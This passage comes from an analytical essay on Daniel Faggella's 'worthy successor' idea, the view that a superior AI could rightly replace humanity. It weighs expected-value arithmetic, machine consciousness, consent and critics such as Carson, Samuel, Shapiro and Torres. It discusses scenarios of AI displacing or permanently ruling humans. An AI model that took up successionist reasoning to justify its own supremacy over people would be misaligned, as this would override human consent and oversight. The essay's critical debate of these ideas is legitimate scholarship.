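Faggella told Koetsier that going "pedal to the metal" would not automatically produce a worthy successor. He mocked the idea of taking the first thing that "smells like" strong AI, running it on a huge number of chips and expecting value to spread across the galaxy. He wanted coordination and forethought to avoid an arms race, and he thought it might make sense to stay in B2 for a while before moving to B3. His position is easy to misread because the matrix has no axis for time. In the near term, he could support much the same policies as Bengio.

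Faggella's choice of podcast guests also suggests that speed isn't his only aim. Between 13 December 2024 and 24 January 2025, he released four episodes of a series on AGI governance, including one with Connor Leahy about halting the arms race and one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, long a leading voice on the danger of AI, about enhancing humans as a safer path. He later interviewed Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology in *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*. Inviting a guest doesn't mean agreeing with him, so these episodes are weaker evidence than Faggella's own words about arms races.

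Faggella doesn't want to restrain AI development forever, though. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a post in which he wrote that "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life." He disagrees with accelerationists about when and under what conditions to build a successor to humanity, and with preservationists about whether there should ever be one.

His wish for coordination is in some tension with his forecast. On Sutner's podcast he said that humanity would probably fade out not long after AGI arrived and that people would not have much control over how, though they could try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out." If control is that limited, a treaty might achieve little. The two statements are consistent only if people have most of their influence before anyone builds AGI. That makes the attitudes of people now in charge important, and he found those attitudes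 discouraging. In 2018 he had hoped that executives who trusted his firm's advice would listen to him on the larger question. After about 1,000 interviews, he found that most of them did not want to discuss it. They expected that in twenty years their children would still be enjoying the family lake house. He supposed that some thought the subject was science fiction and that others could not think about it and still sleep at night.

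### Eight billion people and one mind

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Faggella. Suppose each of eight billion people has a life with a value of 1, and engineers could create a single mind whose life has a value of 100 billion, but the world has room for either the people or the mind, not both.

On a view that adds up value, the mind's 100 billion outweighs the 8 billion by a factor of 12.5, and it doesn't matter that all of that value is in one place. *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes the simplest way such a being could arise. If moral weight depends on the capacity for happiness, a "utility monster" capable of vastly more happiness than a human might deserve vastly more weight.

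The case for replacement depends on the assumption that there is no room for both people and the mind. If they could coexist, the total would be 108 billion, and coexistence would be the better outcome on the adding view. Adding up value therefore favours replacement only where there is a real conflict over resources or survival.

By the same arithmetic, someone could want a successor and still want to go slowly. Suppose an attempt either produces the mind or destroys everything. The expected value is 100 billion times the chance of success, so someone who holds the adding view would take the gamble at any chance above 8 per cent. Many people would treat this frightening result as a reason to reject the view. But if ten years of careful work raised the chance from 50 to 60 per cent, the gain would be worth 10 billion, more than all the people in the example combined, so someone who held the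 view and expected the work to succeed would wait.

A view that counts only benefits and harms to particular people can reach a different answer. If the engineers replace humanity, eight billion people each lose something. If they don't, no one loses the 100 billion, because the mind that would have enjoyed it never exists. Only the eight billion people could have a complaint, and that would still be true if the value were 100 trillion.

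Such a view therefore *need not* prefer the mind, but some versions of it might. A philosopher could hold that coming into existence benefits the one who comes to exist, in which case the mind's 100 billion would count. The answer also changes once the mind exists, because it is then a particular individual and switching it off would harm it. People who rely on this view to protect humanity would have to do so before anyone builds the successor.

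### A successor that feels nothing

So far the example has assumed that the mind's value is 100 billion. Suppose instead that the machine is brilliant and spreads through the galaxy but feels nothing. If value requires experience, the machine's value is zero, and no conscious being has replaced the eight billion people.

Faggella replies that consciousness is one of the criteria, so such a machine would not be a worthy successor. This answers the charge that he worships power for its own sake, although the wording Sutner quotes, in which moral value follows from capability, makes him more vulnerable to it. His reply also makes clear that a worthy successor needs both feeling and growth in potentia.

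But this criterion is hard to apply because there is no generally accepted test for consciousness in a machine. People infer that other people are conscious from what they do and say and from the similarity of their brains. An AI trained on human writing has learned how humans describe their feelings, so it could describe feelings whether or not it had any, and it has no brain to compare. Theories of consciousness don't settle the matter either, because they could imply opposite conclusions about the same machine. Some tie experience to the way a system processes information, which a computer might copy, while others require the processing to happen in a kind of physical structure that ordinary computers lack.

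Faggella suggested to Koetsier that building AGI by working close to neurons might help make it conscious "in some degree." The idea has some merit, because researchers who connect devices to living brains can ask patients what they experience and match the answers to their brain activity. A machine built on the same principles as the brain would at least resemble the only kind of thing known to be conscious. But nobody knows which resemblances matter for consciousness, and most AI development has taken a different approach.

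His comparison with goldfinches makes the difficulty worse. If humans would be to a successor what birds are to humans, they are badly placed to judge its inner life, or to tell whether its new values are higher or merely strange. Yet under the essay's definition, they must make that judgment gladly, and they would have to get it right beforehand. In the example, someone who adds up value and gives the machine a 5 per cent chance of being conscious should assign it an expected value of 5 billion, less than the 8 billion of the people already there, and should keep the people.

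## How the successor idea spread and what its critics say

Since 2024 Faggella has made the case for a worthy successor largely by asking other people to describe one. In *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, an episode of The Trajectory, he lists the podcast's three questions: who holds power over AGI and what their incentives are, what kind of posthuman future people are heading for or ought to head for, and what to do about it. The podcast's Worthy Successor series focuses on the second question, exploring which posthuman intelligences, in Faggella's words, "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity." The question is based on the assumption that there will be a successor, so a guest who thinks that none would deserve the role has to dispute the question before answering it. Faggella also put a standard question to guests from many fields on Sentient Potential,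 but that question did not include this assumption.

### Three guests

Peter Singer, the moral philosopher in episode 10, is known for his work on animal rights, global poverty and utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much well-being as they can. The episode's title names two goals, joy and the exploration of the good. Hosts usually choose the titles, so this one is better evidence of what the two men discussed than of what Singer endorses. Still, joy is a natural goal for a utilitarian, and a successor that feels nothing could not have it.

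Utilitarians also count a given amount of joy equally, whoever has it. That impartiality helps animals, but it gives humans no special protection against a machine with far more joy than they have. Human suffering would still count in full, though, so the machine could not justify ignoring it. The other goal, exploring the good, is closer to Faggella's potentia because it leaves room for kinds of value that nobody has found yet.

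Brian Thomas Swimme, a cosmologist at the California Institute of Integral Studies, bases his view on the universe as a whole rather than on anyone's feelings. In Faggella's episode 19, *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*, Swimme treats humanity as one expression of a much larger creative process and denies that it is the centre of value. He would rather ask how people can take part wisely in a changing universe than how they can stay relevant forever. This is close to Faggella's picture, but taking part in a process is different from handing it over. To explain what taking part "wisely" means, Swimme also needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. The fact that the universe changes can't provide this, because change produces extinctions as readily as new forms of life.

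Benjamin Bratton, who teaches the philosophy of technology at the University of California, San Diego, raises a different problem. In Faggella's episode 30, *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, Bratton argues that intelligence is not exclusively human or biological. He sees it as a planet-scale process shaped by technology and evolution. If so, people and their machines already belong to one system, and it is hard to say who would succeed whom, or when. But Bratton's claim is about what intelligence is, and someone could accept all of it and still think that the human parts of the system matter most.

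In Singer's tradition, value lies in how individual lives feel. Swimme finds it in a cosmic process, and Bratton questions whether human and machine intelligence are separate. None of them gives humans a privileged place, but that is weak evidence that thoughtful people generally agree with Faggella, because people who find the idea of a worthy successor absurd or repellent are less likely to spend an hour discussing the qualities such a successor should have.

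### A mansion and an academy

Tangermann, writing for the technology site Futurism, describes a weekend party Faggella held at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco, where guests discussed a future in which humanity willingly hands power, or perhaps existence itself, to a superhuman intelligence. Faggella's own LinkedIn post about the party put the guests' companies at "$100 million to $5 billion valuations" and claimed that "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" had come. He said he held it because people at the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity and don't talk about it.

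A more formal event, an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, followed in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, openly opposed Faggella's idea there. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he exclaimed. The journalist Sigal Samuel opened Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) with Carson's words.

Carson rejected the premise that the purpose of AGI is to produce something that takes over from people. A tool is good or bad according to what it does for its users, and improving it does not give it a claim on the future.

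Faggella can accept much of this for now, since he has said it might make sense to keep humans at the core for a while, but he rejects keeping them there permanently. He could also apply his early argument that companies whose AI acts without waiting for human approval will outpace the rest, until AI tools are making most of the decisions.

The practical argument is awkward for Faggella because he also wants treaties. If international rules could hold AI development at a human-centred stage for ten years, it isn't obvious why they couldn't for fifty. If they couldn't hold it for even ten, his own cautious plan fails along with Carson's. His real disagreement with Carson is therefore about value. Carson thinks a future of flourishing humans with excellent tools would be a success, while Faggella thinks it would waste nearly everything that could have existed.

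### Samuel's new humanism

Samuel's article came out on 28 May 2026. Its subtitle called for "a new humanism" before the "AI successionists" win. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. As Torres quotes the article, successionists regard AI as "our rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution. They expect AIs to become humanity's moral superiors, so they think it is wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. They would hand over the world to AI even if humans went extinct as a result.

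This description fits Faggella's goal better than his plan for reaching it. He doesn't think it's wrong to hold machines back in the meantime, and he would hold back any machine that failed his criteria.

Samuel also attacks the outlook behind the idea. Samuel and Illing, who hosts Vox's podcast The Gray Area, discussed how successionism borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence, and why AI is a dangerous thing to worship. Faggella's view does resemble a religion, because in his story life has been climbing towards something greater and people find their purpose in serving it. That doesn't make the view false, but it is a reason to check whether its followers would notice if they were wrong. Faggella does better here than a worshipper would, because he says a successor would be disqualified if it weren't conscious or couldn't keep developing. But nobody can yet test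 a machine for consciousness, so in practice a believer could go on believing whatever the machine was like.

Advocates of a new humanism have their own difficulty in explaining why humans should keep the future. If the reason is a quality such as depth of experience or capacity for love, a machine might one day have more of it, and the reason would then support succession. If the reason is simply being human, they face the question, raised by Singer's work on animals, of why species membership should matter so much.

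I think many humanists would say the best response is to stop ranking minds by value. Parents who save their own child from a fire before the neighbours' children do so because they have a special tie to that child, not because they judge the child more valuable, and most people think this is permissible. Humans could favour humanity in the same way without claiming to be the best minds possible. That would justify refusing to give way to a successor, but not cruelty to one that already existed.

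Torres objects to Samuel's term for a different reason. Torres uses "TESCREAL" to name the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley and argues that the whole movement is tied to a pro-extinctionist outlook, including the people who reject AI successionism because they hope to become posthuman themselves. If Torres is right, a humanist who opposes only a handover to separate machines overlooks most of the people who want the species to end. But "extinction" covers very different cases here. If everyone freely moved to a computer and survived the move, the biological species would end without anyone dying. That might still be a loss, but a different one from a machine outliving eight billion people.

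### Shapiro's "says who?"

The writer David Shapiro, who used to believe the idea, criticised it in November 2026. He still thinks machines will surpass people in practically everything that matters, because no law of physics makes the human body the best vehicle for intelligence and people never stop wanting better machines. But he denies that machines will therefore replace people.

One of Shapiro's reasons is that nobody could make money from a replacement for humanity, so no investor would pay for it. This seems hasty, because investors could fund a replacement without wanting one, by paying for a slightly more capable product each year. Shapiro himself imagines people delegating a little more to machines every year until the machines' will takes precedence, but answers only that he isn't convinced. His other reason is stronger. Advanced technology doesn't force people to want to become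 something else, so they might use superintelligence to perfect the human form and then decide they like it, becoming "hyper-human" rather than posthuman.

He directs his moral objection at Faggella by name. He summarises Faggella as saying that humans have a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside, and he asks, "says who?" He argues that this duty could exist only if humanity were inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and he sees misanthropy in it.

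Shapiro's summary is partly right. Faggella presents the growth of potentia as the great moral good, and The Trajectory's description refers to how "we should define and create a worthy successor." Letting that successor determine the future is a way of stepping aside. But Shapiro leaves out the conditions. Under Faggella's definition, a machine must be superior and people must also have good reason to prefer it before they give way. Faggella also works a good deal on the period before any handover. His series on AGI governance has run to at least twelve episodes, and the reading list for the Bratton episode includes his essay on finding a "Goldilocks zone" for governing AGI.

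Faggella's argument needs only one of Shapiro's three premises, that humanity is in some sense inferior, because a successor has to be worth more. It doesn't require humanity to be unworthy of respect. On his account, fish were a magnificent addition to the world and humans were a greater one, and a person can believe that without despising fish. The argument also doesn't require humanity to be "irredeemable," since his complaint is about the limits of the human mind, not its sins. Shapiro's charge of misanthropy has more to do with tone, and Faggella invited it by calling his own species "dumb apes."

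Shapiro also presents the argument as a claim that machines would be "more morally pure," which confuses two meanings of moral value. It can mean that a being's life counts for a lot, or that the being has moral virtue and treats others well. A newborn baby has moral value in the first sense but not yet in the second. Faggella's two criteria concern how much a successor's life would count, so a machine could meet both and still be merciless. This gap is more serious than the one Shapiro points to, because a person deciding whether to prefer a successor would surely want to know how it would treat her.

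Faggella has to answer the objection "says who?" by arguing that the value of greater minds doesn't depend on anyone's approval, just as the value of human life didn't depend on the approval of fish. This is a coherent reply about value, but it doesn't establish who has the right to act on it.

### Giving away other people's future

Even if a successor were every bit as valuable as Faggella hopes, the people who built it would be giving away a future that belongs to others. A family isn't entitled to a house just because it would make far better use of it than the owner does. Torres (2026) opens *Would the Singularity Foment War?* with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was imagining how he would feel as an outsider: "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

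Faggella defines a worthy successor as one that people should gladly prefer, but that doesn't secure their consent, since some may still refuse it. By this definition, anyone who refuses a machine that meets the standard is making a mistake. Yet consent normally protects people even when they are mistaken. A patient may turn down an operation that would do her good, and the surgeon may argue with her but may not operate.

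Requiring actual consent would be hard. If everybody had to agree, one person could block the successor forever. A majority vote would be more workable, and majorities do bind minorities in ordinary politics, but the losers can usually try again at the next election, and after a handover there might not be one. Faggella could fairly answer that a permanent ban also imposes a choice on people who never agreed to it, including descendants who might have wanted to become something greater. That is a good reason to keep any ban reversible, but it doesn't justify an irreversible handover, because a generation that waits leaves the next one free to choose.

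An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers a compromise. Present human values would govern nearby space, and AIs would use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. The universe is big enough that each side could get most of what it wants. This is a great improvement on Faggella's version, in which humans are left with something like a sugar cube of simulated bliss, for someone who mainly worries about losing home, family and a say in local affairs. Its weakness is enforcement. If the distant minds became vastly more powerful, only their goodwill would keep them to the agreement, and Faggella's criteria don't include goodwill.

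The essay's other arguments help less with consent. It points out that human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, and that a handover only has to be better than the alternative. Both points may be true, but people have some part in a change of values that comes through their own arguments and experience, and they may have none when a machine replaces their rulers. Showing that an outcome is better also doesn't settle who may impose it. The essay notes that on many philosophical views, what is good is what people would want after ideal reflection. This has the same structure as Faggella's "should gladly prefer", and it leaves a person who hasn't reflected and says no in the same position.

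Consent could also disappear without anybody overriding it. If Bratton is right that intelligence is already a shared process, or if Shapiro's gradual scenario happens, there may never be a moment when anyone could ask for consent. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big labs. The man expected a superintelligence to rule over humanity permanently and said, "It's not my preferred outcome." He thought nobody could stop it now, and he feared that the alternative was everyone's death. Teslo objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. The man's attitude also fails Faggella's test, because he was resigned to the handover rather than glad of it.

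A builder can use Faggella's criteria to decide what kind of mind not to put in charge. The criteria don't specify who judges whether a machine has met them, whether the judges must answer to anyone, or what people who object are entitled to. Attendees at an invitation-only symposium can discuss those questions, but they have no authority to settle them for everyone else.

### Attention and influence

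The idea has attracted attention. Vox covered successionism in an article and a podcast episode, and the statistician Olle Häggström has written about people who welcome the end of humanity. *A path to human autonomy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Faggella's essay as relevant reading alongside work by Max Tegmark and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Its inclusion shows that someone thought the essay worth arguing with, but not necessarily that they agreed with it. Similarly, a famous guest's appearance on a podcast or a founder's attendance at a party doesn't necessarily mean that they endorse the idea.

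Evidence of influence would be something like a lab writing one of Faggella's criteria into its plans, a government citing him in a policy, or somebody in charge crediting him with a change of mind. Neither the accounts of his events nor his critics report anything like this. Samuel's own definition suggests a lack of influence, since it describes most AI companies as aiming to align AI with human values, an aim successionists are supposed to oppose.

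Similar views among powerful people don't show that Faggella influenced them. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk, who runs an AI developer, wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk didn't mention Faggella, and the two could easily have reached the idea separately. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a possible explanation, which is that people close to AI find its risks painful to think about, and believing that replacement is heroic, desirable or inevitable relieves the pain. If that is how such beliefs spread, they would appear in the labs whether or not anyone there had heard of a worthy successor.
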